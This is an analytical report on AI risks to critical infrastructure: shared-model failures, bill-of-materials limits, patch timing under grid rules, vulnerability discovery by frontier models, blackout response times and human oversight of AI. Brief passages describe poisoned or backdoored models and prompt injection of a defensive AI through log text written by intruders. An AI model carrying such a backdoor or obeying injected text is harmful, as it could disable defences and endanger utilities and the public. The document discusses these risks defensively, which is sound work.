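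Choosing a second model from a different company should lower β, although both companies may have trained on much of the same web text, including the same poisoned data. The pressure switch on the pump has no training data and shares almost nothing with either model, but it stays independent only as long as nobody sets its trip point on the assistant's advice.

The same arithmetic applies to neighbouring utilities that rely on the same model. Suppose two of them lend each other crews and spare pumps in an emergency, and each has a serious AI failure in 1% of weeks. If the failures were independent, then when one utility had a failure, the other would have one in the same week 1% of the time. If 10% of failures affected both utilities (a β of 10%), that figure would be about 11%. Each utility would still fail in only 1% of weeks, but its neighbour would be less likely to be able to help when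 it did.

Operators that use different products may still depend on the same model. *The Invisible Backbone*, a report by the US advocacy group ARI, argues that flaws in one model can spread to the software built on it because only a handful of companies supply such models to many sectors. It cites a 2025 survey in which 51% of professional developers used AI tools every day. Competing vendors of pump controllers could ship the same mistake because their programmers used the same coding assistant. ARI wants the US government to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, so it has a reason to stress the danger. A large supplier, however, can afford a security team that no small utility could, and its fixes reach all its customers.

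### Two outages that did not involve AI

In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed customers' Windows computers. The crashes disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks in many countries at the same time, although these organizations had little in common except CrowdStrike's security software. CrowdStrike soon withdrew the update, but recovery took much longer because staff had to repair many machines by hand.

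The Amazon Web Services outage in October 2025 began with a fault in the automated system that manages internet address records for a database service in one US region. Other Amazon services that depended on that database also failed, as did many customers' websites and apps. Engineers restored the records first, and the dependent services recovered later. Some affected organisations had no contract with Amazon and depended on it only through their suppliers.

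Both cases show that one supplier's mistake can stop many organisations at once, and that some of them may not know they are exposed. They are a weaker guide to what a faulty model would do to a utility. People responded straight away because a crashed computer is obvious, whereas an assistant's slightly wrong advice about chlorine could go unnoticed for weeks. CrowdStrike's engineers also knew which file to withdraw, but if a utility suspects a backdoor in its model, nobody may know whether the previous version had it too.

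In another respect, the comparison makes AI look worse than it is. If the assistant simply goes offline, the controllers keep the pumps running and the operator uses the paper manual. The loss is small as long as the utility has kept the manual and doesn't rely on the assistant for something the controllers don't do.

### Does AI create new cascades between sectors?

A shared supplier can cause many failures at once, but in a cascade, strictly speaking, one failure causes the next. For example, a power cut stops the water pumps, and the lack of water then shuts down a hospital. Thapa and colleagues argue that AI adds new ways for this to happen. In one of their examples, someone poisons a demand forecast, the grid operator schedules the wrong generation, relays trip, and the outage spreads to other systems.

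Each step is possible, but most of the chain predates AI. Relays have long tripped in sequence, and a conventional model or a tired analyst can also produce a bad forecast. AI adds another way to corrupt the forecast, and perhaps a way to corrupt several companies' forecasts at once.

The argument about speed is also weaker than it sounds, because failures already spread through a power grid in seconds. Thapa and colleagues contrast physical failures, which they describe as spreading over hours and leaving people time to respond, with AI-mediated ones that could spread at the speed of automation. The contrast fits better where a person used to link two systems, such as a planner who read the grid operator's forecast before rescheduling the pumps. If an agent now does that job, an error can pass from one sector to the other without anyone looking at it.

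AI could also lead utilities to act in unison without any error or attack. If 30 water utilities ask the same assistant for the cheapest hour to fill their tanks, it may give them all the same hour. Each answer would be sensible on its own, but together they would cause a sudden jump in demand on the grid. Grid operators know this problem from water heaters on timers. With AI, it would differ mainly in being larger and harder to predict.

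The review's 23 sources on the spread of failures offer little evidence that any of this happens. Thapa and colleagues attribute the lack of evidence to the difficulty of observing and validating such cascades, and claim only that AI "plausibly introduces new coupling pathways". The case for shared exposure is fairly strong because the outages show the mechanism in ordinary software, but no documented incident supports the argument for a new kind of cascade between sectors.

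### What a bill of materials can show

A software bill of materials (SBOM) lists a program's components, with their suppliers and versions. When someone discovers a flaw in a common library, an operator with good SBOMs can look up which of its products contain that library. CISA and its partners tell operators to request SBOMs from their vendors, and to keep an inventory of their own AI components and anything that relies on them.

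The agencies treat AI as software, so an AI system's software bill of materials (SBOM) has the same minimum contents as any other program's. An SBOM might name every library in an AI assistant but leave out the training data. An AI bill of materials (AIBOM) is meant to fill that gap by adding models, datasets and other AI-specific parts. A G7 working group has discussed what the extra entries might be, but Thapa and colleagues describe AIBOM tools as immature.

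Even a complete and truthful AIBOM would not show that a model is safe. If Hu and colleagues had published one for their poisoned model, it could have listed the correct dataset and training software, and a digital signature could have confirmed that nobody had altered the weights since. These records would all have been accurate because the data was poisoned before anything was signed. Thapa and colleagues make the general point that provenance records show where a component came from and whether it has changed, but operators still need to test how it behaves and limit what it can do.

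Signatures help against an attacker who alters a model after its release, because the altered copy will fail if the utility checks it against the original developer's signature. The check offers no protection when the utility deliberately downloads a version modified by a stranger, since the stranger can sign that version too.

An AIBOM may be most useful for finding products that could fail for the same reason. Regulators can compare suppliers across a whole sector, as some financial regulators have begun to do for banks, but a small water utility can start by asking each vendor which model its product uses. The vendor has to include the version and update the answer whenever the model changes. If an assistant and the tool that checks it use the same model, the utility should count them as little more than one safeguard.

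## Can procedures built for stable equipment keep up?

A bill of materials is accurate only until somebody changes a component. Industrial sites have mostly avoided this problem by changing very little. If a pumping station's controller runs the same firmware (the software built into a device) for ten years, its backups, asset records and test results stay valid for those ten years. Frontier AI makes it harder to keep equipment unchanged. AI models can find flaws in old software faster than plants can install the fixes, and if a utility adopts AI itself, the model may change without any action by the utility's staff.

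### Why a ten-minute update takes months

Installing a patch on a SCADA server may take ten minutes, but checking it takes much longer. The control software's vendor has to confirm that its product still works with the patched operating system. The utility's engineers then try the patch on a spare server, test the alarms and commands, and wait for a planned outage. After installing it, they repeat the tests on the live system, make a new backup and update the written procedures. At a site with two evenly spaced outages a year, a patch that is ready on a random day waits three months on average.

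Engineers follow these procedures because a bad patch can stop a plant, just as an intruder can. CrowdStrike's faulty update in 2024 crashed so many computers partly because it reached them so quickly.

Some equipment can't meet modern security requirements. In 2008, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees the reliability of the US grid, created exceptions to its security rules so that power companies wouldn't have to scrap long-lived equipment early. In Order No. 919, FERC (2026) reports that the Edison Electric Institute, a trade association, expects companies to need these exceptions more often as standards require features that devices such as protective relays lack.

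### How a configuration becomes evidence

The rules for the North American grid show how much security depends on stability. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards for the high-voltage grid, and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. These standards don't apply to water utilities. Among other things, CIP-010 covers configurations and CIP-007 covers patches.

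Under CIP-010, a power company records a baseline for its more important control systems. The baseline lists the operating system or firmware, the installed software, the open network ports and the security patches. Staff must authorise any change from the baseline, check that it hasn't weakened certain security controls, and update the record within 30 days. For the highest-impact systems, they also look for unrecorded changes at least every 35 days.

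An auditor can use the baseline to see what the company approved. Security staff can use it to spot tampering, because a program that is neither in the baseline nor authorised needs an explanation. This works well when changes are rare, but if a system changes many times a day, staff will struggle to tell an intruder's change from a colleague's.

NERC's *CIP-007-6*, the version in force, lets a company use an installation record or a dated plan as evidence of compliance for patches. Such documents show whether the company followed its process, but not whether an intruder could get in.

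Regulators have already begun to relax the assumption of a fixed baseline, for reasons that have little to do with AI. Order No. 919 approves new versions of 11 standards to accommodate virtualisation, in which one physical computer runs several software-defined machines that staff can create, move or delete. A record tied to a particular server doesn't suit such machines, so the new CIP-010 allows other ways of managing change. In its guide *Virtualization in the CIP Environment* (2026), the law firm Morgan Lewis expects the most significant operational changes to fall under CIP-007 and CIP-010. NERC asked for approval in July 2024, and the new versions become mandatory almost four years later, in 2028, although companies may adopt them earlier (Troutman Energy Report, *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions*, 2026).

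### Seventy days to make a plan

CIP-007-6 requires a power company to assess newly released security patches at least once every 35 days. Within 35 days of finishing the assessment, the company must install each applicable patch, or write or revise a dated plan to mitigate the flaw. If a patch comes out just after an assessment, the company can therefore take 70 days to install it or plan a mitigation.

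The plan has no maximum length. NERC's guidance allows a date such as "at next scheduled outage of at least two days duration", and a senior manager can approve an extension. According to the guidance, companies may also have to postpone changes during high demand or threatening weather. Companies therefore have seventy days to decide what to do, but the flaw may remain for much longer.

We can compare this with attackers' speed using *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), a report by VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws. The report covers 495 flaws that VulnCheck added to its list of known exploited flaws in the first half of 2026. It counts the days from a flaw's publication in the public CVE catalogue to the earliest evidence that attackers used it. The table uses the publication date as the patch date, though the two sometimes differ.

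| Days after release | What the company must have done by then | Share of the 495 flaws that attackers had already used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | 23% |
| 31 | Nothing, if it had just finished an assessment | 39% |
| 35 | Assessed the patch | 39% to 50% |
| 70 | Installed the patch or written a plan | 39% to 50% |
| 80 | Whatever the plan requires | 50% |
| 365 | Whatever the plan requires | 70% |

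A company that installed every patch on the first day instead of the 70th would have fixed an additional 15% to 27% of these flaws before attackers first used them. For another 23%, even the first day would have been too late. Attackers first used the rest, at least half of the total, after day 70, including 30% of the total after more than a year. A plan that waits 18 months for an outage to install patches therefore isn't safe just because the period of early attacks has passed.

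The trend depends on the measure. VulnCheck found that the median delay fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80, but the share of flaws exploited on or before publication also fell, from 29% to 23%. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates a mean of −7 days for 2025, so exploitation began a week before the patch on average. The mean was 63 days in 2018 and −1 in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A few flaws exploited months before their patches can make the mean negative even if attackers exploit most flaws after the patch.

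By Google's figures, a company that took 70 days to fix a flaw was roughly keeping pace with the average attacker in 2018 and was far behind by 2024. Most of that change happened before any model could find flaws as well as the ones released in 2026, so AI can't be the main cause. The figures also cover software in general, and attackers give much more attention to a flaw in a web server than to one in a pump controller.

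### What Mythos Preview found

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had anything similar. Anthropic (2026) named 11 outside partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. None of them is mainly a maker of industrial controllers. The project had about 50 partners in all, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more would join.

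Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and published more detail about those.

| Open-source flaws, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| All flaws reported by the model | 23,019 |
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
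| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real flaws | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Of those disclosed, patched | 75 |

People confirmed a flaw in 91% of the model's findings that they checked, but the model had overstated the severity of many of those flaws. The 530 disclosures include 175 that nobody had checked before they were sent, because some maintainers asked to receive reports directly. Other maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches.

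Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds it odd that almost none of the flaws have been patched, and objects that Anthropic withholds the details. Withholding them is partly justified because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers, but it leaves outsiders unable to check most of the claims. Anthropic attributes the low count to the project's early stage, overworked maintainers and patches it may have missed. It also says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. That average probably covers only flaws that already have a patch, and the project is only a few weeks old, so slower fixes can't have been counted yet.

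Schneier also rejects the claim that Mythos Preview is better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic's best evidence comes from Mozilla. While testing Mythos Preview, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of the Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6. The comparison includes only one other model, also from Anthropic, and uses two different versions of the browser. For a power company, the ranking of models matters less than the total number of flaws they find.

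Anthropic's May update doesn't name any industrial control product, and the nearest example is wolfSSL, an encryption library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview found a way to forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and the library's developers have since fixed the flaw. Because wolfSSL is designed for small devices, some industrial equipment probably contains it. But a utility can't install the fixed library on a controller by itself. The controller's manufacturer first has to build the library into new firmware and test it. The utility then has to run its own tests and wait for an outage to install the firmware.

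### More patches, and equipment that gets none

Anthropic reports that a recent release from the security company Palo Alto Networks contained over five times as many patches as usual, and that Microsoft expects the number of its own patches to keep growing. Leo Simonovich, who heads industrial cybersecurity at Siemens Energy, predicts in the trade magazine POWER that infrastructure operators will see more frequent patches and "a glut of unsupported software and firmware" this year. He reasons that suppliers can't afford to fix everything, so many will secure their current products and stop supporting old ones. Siemens Energy sells industrial security and Simonovich gives no figures, but his prediction makes sense because patching a 15-year-old product brings in no new sales.

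How much work a surge of fixes creates depends on whether they arrive together or separately. Five times as many fixes in one release may still need only one installation and one outage, but separate patches each have to be assessed. If a power company receives 200 patches in a 35-day cycle and spends half an hour assessing each, the work takes 100 hours, or about half of one engineer's time. Five times as many patches would need two and a half engineers, more than a small company probably has.

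The NERC rule makes this worse because it applies regardless of how much risk a patch removes. One criticism, from a commentary on the power industry website Energy Central, is that a company can't skip an applicable patch that addresses little or no risk, even if the time would be better spent on a more dangerous flaw elsewhere.

Unsupported equipment poses the opposite problem. ReliabilityFirst's *Patch Management Mitigation Plans* (2018), an article from one of the grid's regional oversight bodies, points out that the patch requirement covers only flaws that have a released patch. Under NERC's guidance, a company needn't track a patch source for a device that has none, for example because the vendor no longer exists. If a supplier stops supporting an old relay, the company using it may therefore have less paperwork just as its risk increases. Other requirements, such as closing unneeded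 ports, still apply, and ReliabilityFirst advises companies to track all flaws anyway.

### When the AI is the part that changes

An AI component is harder to keep stable than a relay, and its configuration record may not show that it has changed. Suppose the water utility uses a predictive model to warn of worn pump bearings and a language model rented from a vendor to explain alarms.

The predictive model can become less accurate without changing, because it receives data unlike its training data. CISA and its partners call this model drift and note that changes to the production process can cause it. If the utility fits a new motor drive, healthy pumps may vibrate differently and the model may miss real wear, even though the model file still matches the approved version exactly.

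To detect drift, the utility has to compare the model's predictions with what actually happened, and this takes a long time when failures are rare. Suppose the model used to catch 90% of failing bearings and now catches 60%, and two bearings fail each year. After five years and ten failures, the worse model would still have about a one in six chance of catching at least eight. The utility would do better to retest the model whenever it changes the pumps, using vibration data from the new arrangement.

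The language model can change without the utility knowing. Its vendor may replace the model, rewrite its instructions or adjust its filters, while the product's name and the version of the application on the operator's screen remain the same. Some of the Australian operators in the CSIRO interviews complained about vendors doing this. The utility could send the same 100 test questions every week and compare the answers, but these vary even when nothing has changed, so a few extra mistakes might be chance. A contract that requires the vendor to give notice of every change would be more reliable. The utility would then have to repeat its acceptance tests each time.

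A vendor can also retire a model version. If each version lasts two years, a controller with a 15-year life will outlast seven of them. Once a version is retired, engineers can't go back to it if the new one causes trouble, a safeguard they usually rely on. Engineers also normally decide when to make a change, but the vendor sets the retirement date, and the utility has to finish testing the new version by then or manage without the assistant.

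| What happens | What the utility's records show | What it has to revalidate |
|---|---|---|
| The plant changes and the model drifts | An unchanged, approved model | Predictions against recent outcomes, and after every change to the process |
| The vendor updates the model silently | The same product and application version | All acceptance tests, once the utility learns of the update |
| The vendor retires the version | A version that no longer runs | The replacement model, along with the instructions, procedures and limits written for the old one |

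A utility can avoid silent updates and forced retirement by running an open-weight model on its own servers, where it can keep one version for as long as the servers last. But the model can still drift, and the utility becomes responsible for replacing it if somebody finds a serious weakness. A power company couldn't rely on CIP-010's checks to catch drift, because they cover security controls such as ports and patches, and a model could pass them all while giving worse advice.

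### How much an unpatched flaw matters

Operators have good reason not to panic about the number of flaws, since attackers never use most of them. The *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* from Rapid7, another security company, says 0.8% of the flaws disclosed in 2025 were exploited, although that was at least eight times the 2022 rate. By mid-year, VulnCheck had counted 126 published CVE entries from Glasswing's 23,000 findings and could confirm attacks using only one of them. That number will probably rise, because the entries were new and half the flaws on VulnCheck's list took attackers 80 days or more to exploit.

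A flaw may also make little difference to the plant. If the flaw can crash the operator's screen, the controller will still keep the tank full. If the controller obeys any command that reaches it, as many do, an attacker on the same network doesn't need a flaw to stop the pump. In Rapid7's figures on how attackers first get in, accounts without a second login check made up 43.9% and exploited flaws only 7%. In Booz Allen's laboratory, too, the models mostly used default passwords and the devices' own protocols, which faster patching would not have removed.

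The share of OT flaws that attackers can't reach is much less certain, because it depends on each site's network. Assessments of reachability also go out of date, since a flaw that was protected by a firewall last year may be exposed once somebody opens a connection for a contractor or a new AI tool.

Compensating controls can replace some patches, and the NERC rule explicitly allows them. Its guidance notes that disabling one service may address several flaws at once. Simonovich recommends lists of approved programs, firewalls and segmentation for equipment that no longer gets patches. But Booz Allen's test suggests that network controls are weaker substitutes for patches than physical controls, such as a motor's local-control setting.

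In *The cybersecurity treadmill has a speed limit. AI is blowing past it*, Steffenson argues for relying much more on physical safeguards. He manages research at Idaho National Laboratory, which developed the method he recommends. Engineers identify the functions that must not fail and redesign them so that a digital attack can't cause the worst outcome. The pressure switch at the pumping station, for example, keeps an attack from bursting the main, and it needs no patch when somebody finds a flaw in SCADA. Steffenson says redesign is becoming more competitive as digital defence gets more expensive, but he gives no figures, and a utility with dozens of old stations can't rebuild them all at once.

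Defenders can use the same models as attackers. In the three weeks after Anthropic released Claude Security, a tool for scanning code, one of the company's publicly available models helped patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this patching went faster than it did for open-source software largely because companies were fixing their own code. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* quotes Garrity, a VulnCheck researcher, who thinks frontier models are so far "more likely to give cyber defenders an advantage".

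Garrity is probably right about software whose makers can deliver a fix within days. Plants get less of the benefit, and they get it later. A manufacturer can use a model to remove flaws from next year's controller, but a utility may not buy one for another decade. Attackers can also compare the old and new versions of patched software to see what the developers fixed. This hardly matters for a browser that updates itself overnight, but a power company that has to wait six months for an outage to install the patch is exposed the whole time. The more flaws defenders find and fix, the more of these unpatched flaws the company has at once.

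## Can people still decide in time?

Infrastructure has never relied on people for its fastest decisions, as the relays at the pumping station show. AI matters more for the slower work of diagnosing problems and choosing what to do about them, which engineers left to people because nobody could write a reliable rule for it.

### From milliseconds to hours

| Timescale | Example | Who or what decides |
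|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | A relay disconnects a short circuit | Fixed logic, with limits that an engineer chose in advance |
| Seconds | Power stations raise their output when the grid's frequency falls, and automatic schemes disconnect customers if it keeps falling | Fixed logic |
| Minutes | An operator works out why a tank is losing pressure and switches to a backup supply | People, with software that informs them |
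| Hours | Managers decide which districts get power or water back first | People, often from several organisations |

A fixed rule works for the fastest decisions because the right response hardly depends on the cause. A short circuit has to be disconnected whether a digger or a squirrel caused it. For decisions made over minutes, the cause matters a great deal. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025) note in *Managing the unexpected* that plants typically don't automate recovery from alarms because the possible causes vary so widely. They simulated three such situations at a formaldehyde plant. In the hardest, the cooling fails and alarms flood the screen. The control-room operator has to keep the reactor from overheating for 18 minutes, by which time a colleague at the equipment should have fixed the fault.

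Decisions that take hours usually involve trade-offs between groups of people, and somebody has to answer for them afterwards.

A language model usually needs seconds or more to write an answer, so it is far too slow to replace a relay. But it can read a manual and a day of logs much faster than an operator. Its speed therefore matters most for decisions that used to take minutes or hours, and both operators and attackers can use it for those.

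### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

People can have little time to decide even when no AI is involved. On 28 April 2025, the power grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in less than 90 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost electricity. The *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, attributes the blackout to a combination of factors that includes neither AI nor a cyberattack.

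The grid's voltage rose too high. Power stations and devices called shunt reactors can hold voltage down by absorbing reactive power. When a station disconnects to protect itself from high voltage, it stops absorbing, so the voltage rises further and may force the next station to disconnect.

| Time | Seconds after the first major trip | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | | Two episodes of oscillation; operators in Spain and France reduced exports and reconnected lines |
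| 12:32:00 | −57 | Voltage began to rise at many points |
| 12:32:57 | 0 | A transformer near Granada tripped, which cut off 355 MW of generation |
| 12:33:16 | 19 | Another 727 MW disconnected near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 20 to 21 | Another 928 MW disconnected in several regions |
| 12:33:19 | 22 | Spain and Portugal began to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | 24 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnected |
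| 12:33:24 | 27 | The last link to France disconnected |

Operators had controlled the oscillations within minutes, but their measures also raised the voltage. They had disconnected some of the shunt reactors during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and staff had to reconnect them manually. At 12:32, about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use. The first major trip came less than a minute later, before the operators could connect the rest.

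POWER's *Anatomy of a Blackout* reports that, in the panel's simulations, more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. An operator might have reconnected more reactors in the ten minutes after the oscillations ended. But by 12:32 the voltage had settled within its normal range, so the operator would have seen little reason to hurry.

The automatic systems were fast enough but did the wrong thing for this fault. Some power stations disconnected at voltages the rules required them to withstand, or without the short delay that would have let a spike pass. The schemes for disconnecting customers worked as intended, but they were designed mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. They couldn't stop a collapse caused by high voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage because it lightens the load on the lines.

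The panel recommends better voltage control and defence plans that can handle fast voltage changes. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary of the investigation, describes the solutions as already deployable. So where people are too slow, operators may need better fixed logic more than they need a model that can reason about the fault.

People had far more time to restore the supply, and still found it difficult. Portugal's grid was fully back at 00:22 the next morning and Spain's at about 04:00. POWER reports that attempts to restart the grid locally failed in several regions, including Galicia and Andalucía, which then had to take power from neighbouring areas. Voice communication failures also slowed the work. *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* (González, 2026) reports that the regulator warned in October 2026 that nobody had ever fully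 tested the restoration process. Having hours to decide helps less if the people involved have never practised the whole procedure.

### Where the minutes go

To judge whether people can still intervene in an attack or an AI failure, a utility needs to know how long its whole response takes. Security researchers often report how accurate a detector is or how quickly it runs. Thapa and colleagues argue that operators should instead measure detection-to-containment time, which starts when the unsafe event starts and ends when someone confirms that it is contained. It is a sum:

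detection + validation + escalation + approval + action + confirmation

Validation here includes working out what the alert means for the plant, so a detector that reacts in a second may save no time if nobody can tell what its alert is about.

Suppose an intruder gets through the water utility's firewall at 2 a.m., and monitoring software raises an alarm three minutes later. An analyst checks whether the strange login belongs to a contractor, then phones the plant engineer on call. The engineer wakes a manager, who has to agree before anyone cuts the link between the office and the plant. Someone then cuts it and makes sure the intruder has lost contact. The times in this table are illustrative and given in minutes.

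| Step | Current procedure | Instant detection | AI helps with validation | AI helps, and managers approved the action in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Validation | 25 | 25 | 5 | 5 |
| Escalation | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Approval | 15 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Action | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Confirmation | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | **60** | **57** | **40** | **15** |

One model in Booz Allen's laboratory took just over 16 minutes to get from the perimeter to acting in the control zone. The utility's current procedure takes 60 minutes, which is 44 minutes too slow against an intruder that fast. Validation is the longest step, and together with escalation and approval it takes 50 minutes. A perfect detector would save three minutes. Only the last procedure is fast enough, because it both shortens validation and removes the two phone calls.

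AI may well shorten validation. Insane Cyber's *From 120 Hours to 10 Minutes* describes an investigation of a real industrial site in which a frontier model produced a "solid first pass" in about ten minutes. The company estimates that one of its best analysts would have needed 120 hours. It sells industrial security and told the story in a conversation with an Anthropic executive, so both sides had something to gain from it. A first pass also needs checking. Even at face value, ten minutes would be slow for this purpose. If validation took ten minutes instead of five in the last column, the utility would cut the link after 15 minutes and confirm containment after 20.

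Before those 16 minutes begin, attackers have to get through the office network, where the utility has another chance to notice them. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, says that attackers spent more than six months inside Ukrainian power companies' networks before a strike that lasted 30 minutes. It expects AI to shorten the preparation as well. It also cites a laboratory study by researchers from Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University in which AI took 12 to 70 minutes to compromise networks of 25 to 50 machines. The 60-minute procedure would catch only some of the slower intrusions in that range.

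### How long the process can wait

Once an intruder reaches the controls, the time until harm depends on the physical process. If the intruder stops the pump when the tank holds five hours' supply, the utility can take an hour to respond and still have four hours left. If the intruder runs the pump against a closed valve, the pressure in the main can rise from 6 bar to its 10-bar limit in eight seconds, at the rate of 0.5 bar per second used earlier. Eight seconds was always too short for any procedure that involves a phone call, so the main is protected by a pressure monitor, which is no less effective against a faster attacker.

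Between these extremes, a process may lose its ability to recover before anyone notices a problem. In one case in *RISK* (2026), the controls needed about 0.35 seconds more to recover than the process had left. In another, about 45 litres of under-treated water had entered the pipes after the dosing point by the time the problem was detected. That amount is small, but it shows that a utility can't judge its response time without calculating how long each process can tolerate a fault.

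This calculation shows which decisions people can still make in time. The utility can keep its current approvals for the tank even if attackers use AI, but it has to rely on fixed protection for the main. The difficult cases are those in which harm takes between a few minutes and an hour, such as a wrong chemical dose that hasn't yet reached customers.

### Whether people catch bad advice

Keeping a person in the process only helps if that person notices when the AI is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount evidence against it, can keep them from noticing. An operator might accept a wrong explanation for an alarm, or overlook a problem because the software didn't flag it. Both have happened with ordinary automation, for example in aviation. Thapa and colleagues think that language models make it harder for operators to know how much to trust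 a system, because the models' output is persuasive.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked annotations suggested by AI. Participants corrected fewer errors when a correction took extra work, and also when they had a more favourable opinion of AI. A work-order system in which "approve" takes one click and "reject" requires a written explanation could therefore lead people to approve faulty AI suggestions.

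But automation bias looks smaller when experts do their own jobs. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The four that did not all used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies of this kind that did find bias had much weaker evidence for it. Many of the other studies paid online workers to make judgements they had no stake in and knew nothing about, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, so the workers had little reason to check the AI's answers.

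*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) studied pathologists who received AI advice, sometimes under time pressure. The AI improved their performance overall, though they were often reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, even correct ones. Clear-cut automation bias occurred at a rate of about 7%. Time pressure did not make it more frequent, although there may have been too few cases to detect a difference. But when pathologists erred, time pressure seemed to bring their answers closer to the AI's wrong ones. These findings are mildly reassuring about how often a hurried control room operator would follow bad advice, but less so about how large the resulting error would be.

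These experiments probably don't show what happens when an AI system is nearly always right. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a study of emergency medicine, used simulated advice that was right 75% of the time, as earlier experiments had. Someone who sees a mistake in one of every four answers has good reason to keep checking. An operator whose assistant makes one serious mistake in 500 answers may not see one for months, and so has much less reason to expect one on any given shift.

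Evidence from control rooms is scarce. Amazu and colleagues came fairly close by testing people in a simulated plant. They divided 92 participants into four groups of 23 and gave the fourth group an AI decision aid in addition to filtered alarms and on-screen procedures. Comparing this group with the third can therefore isolate the AI's effect. However, the participants were mostly engineering students, with an average age of 25, and had none of the habits, good or bad, that an operator develops over ten years with the same equipment.

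Operators can also lose skill when they have less to do. Amazu and colleagues describe operators who monitor automation for long periods and then suddenly become critical when it fails. Suppose an operator used to diagnose 40 unusual faults a year, and an assistant now handles 38 of them. The operator handles the other two, which are likely to be the hardest, with one-twentieth of the practice. The AI may reduce total mistakes and still leave the utility less prepared for when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

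### When the defence stops the plant

If people are too slow, the utility could let software cut off intruders without waiting for human approval. BlueDot Impact argues that faster attacks may leave operators with little choice but to rely on AI for critical decisions, and that this brings new dangers. An attacker who poisoned the data behind a defensive AI might be able to switch off the defence or use it as a way in. The AI is also exposed to prompt injection, because it has to read logs and intruders can sometimes write text into them.

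The software will also respond to some harmless events. Suppose the monitoring system raises ten false alarms a day and the utility has one real intrusion a year. Then only about one alarm in 3,650 is real. If an AI checker dismisses 99% of the false alarms, the software that acts on the rest will still respond to about 36 harmless events a year. These numbers are invented, but real intrusions are so rare at most utilities that false alarms will probably far outnumber them.

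Whether the utility can tolerate 36 false responses depends on what the software does. If it cuts the link between the office and the plant, planners lose their data for an hour but the pumps keep running. If it stops the pumps, the utility causes the kind of outage it was trying to prevent. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline interrupted its customers' fuel supply by shutting down its own pipelines in response to ransomware.

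An attacker can also provoke an automatic shutdown. Stopping the pumps normally requires a login and some idea of how the controller works, but if defensive software stops them whenever it detects a suspicious command, an intruder only has to send one. Thapa and colleagues warn that attackers could exploit protective AI in this way, and that several protective systems on the same equipment could reinforce a disturbance instead of damping it. They give no example involving AI, but something similar happened without it when the Spanish power stations each disconnected to protect themselves and together brought down the grid. If many solar farms bought the same defensive product, one false alert might disconnect them all at once.

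Some designers accept a slower response in exchange for human judgement. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes a language model for virtual power plants, which are groups of small generators and batteries that a company runs as one. The model reads device logs, names the attack it suspects, cites log entries as evidence and recommends a response, but it can't carry out the recommendation. This should shorten validation without giving an attacker an automatic shutdown to trigger, though escalation and approval would remain as slow as before. The model can only choose from a list of attack types that the operator gives it, which had four entries in one evaluation. The list probably reduces invented explanations, but the model would be unable to correctly name a new kind of attack.

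### Deciding before the emergency

Utilities can divide control between people and AI differently from task to task. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) distinguishes four such divisions and recommends different ones for different tasks. The last column of this table applies them to the water utility.

| Oversight mode | What people do | Where Sharma and Pursiainen would use it | At the water utility |
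|---|---|---|---|
| Human out of the loop | Nothing during operation, but designers build in limits and a fallback | Balancing loads in milliseconds or stopping an electrical cascade | The controller adjusts the pump's speed within fixed limits |
| Human on the loop | Watch, and interrupt or take over if necessary | Predictive maintenance and steady operation | Software chooses which pump to run, and an operator can override it |
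| Human in the loop | Approve each action before it happens | Restoring service and other high-consequence decisions | An engineer approves a change to a trip point |
| Human in command | Set the goals, limits and rules in advance | Crises, cyber conflict and disaster recovery | Managers decide when software may cut the office link |

The difference between having a person "on the loop" and "in the loop" can decide whether a mistake reaches the plant. An action goes ahead if the operator on the loop is too busy to stop it, but waits if the engineer in the loop is too busy to approve it. Waiting is safer when the action would change a trip point, but could be disastrous during an attack. Supervision from on the loop only works when harm takes longer than it takes to notice the problem and step in, which is true of the tank but not of the main.

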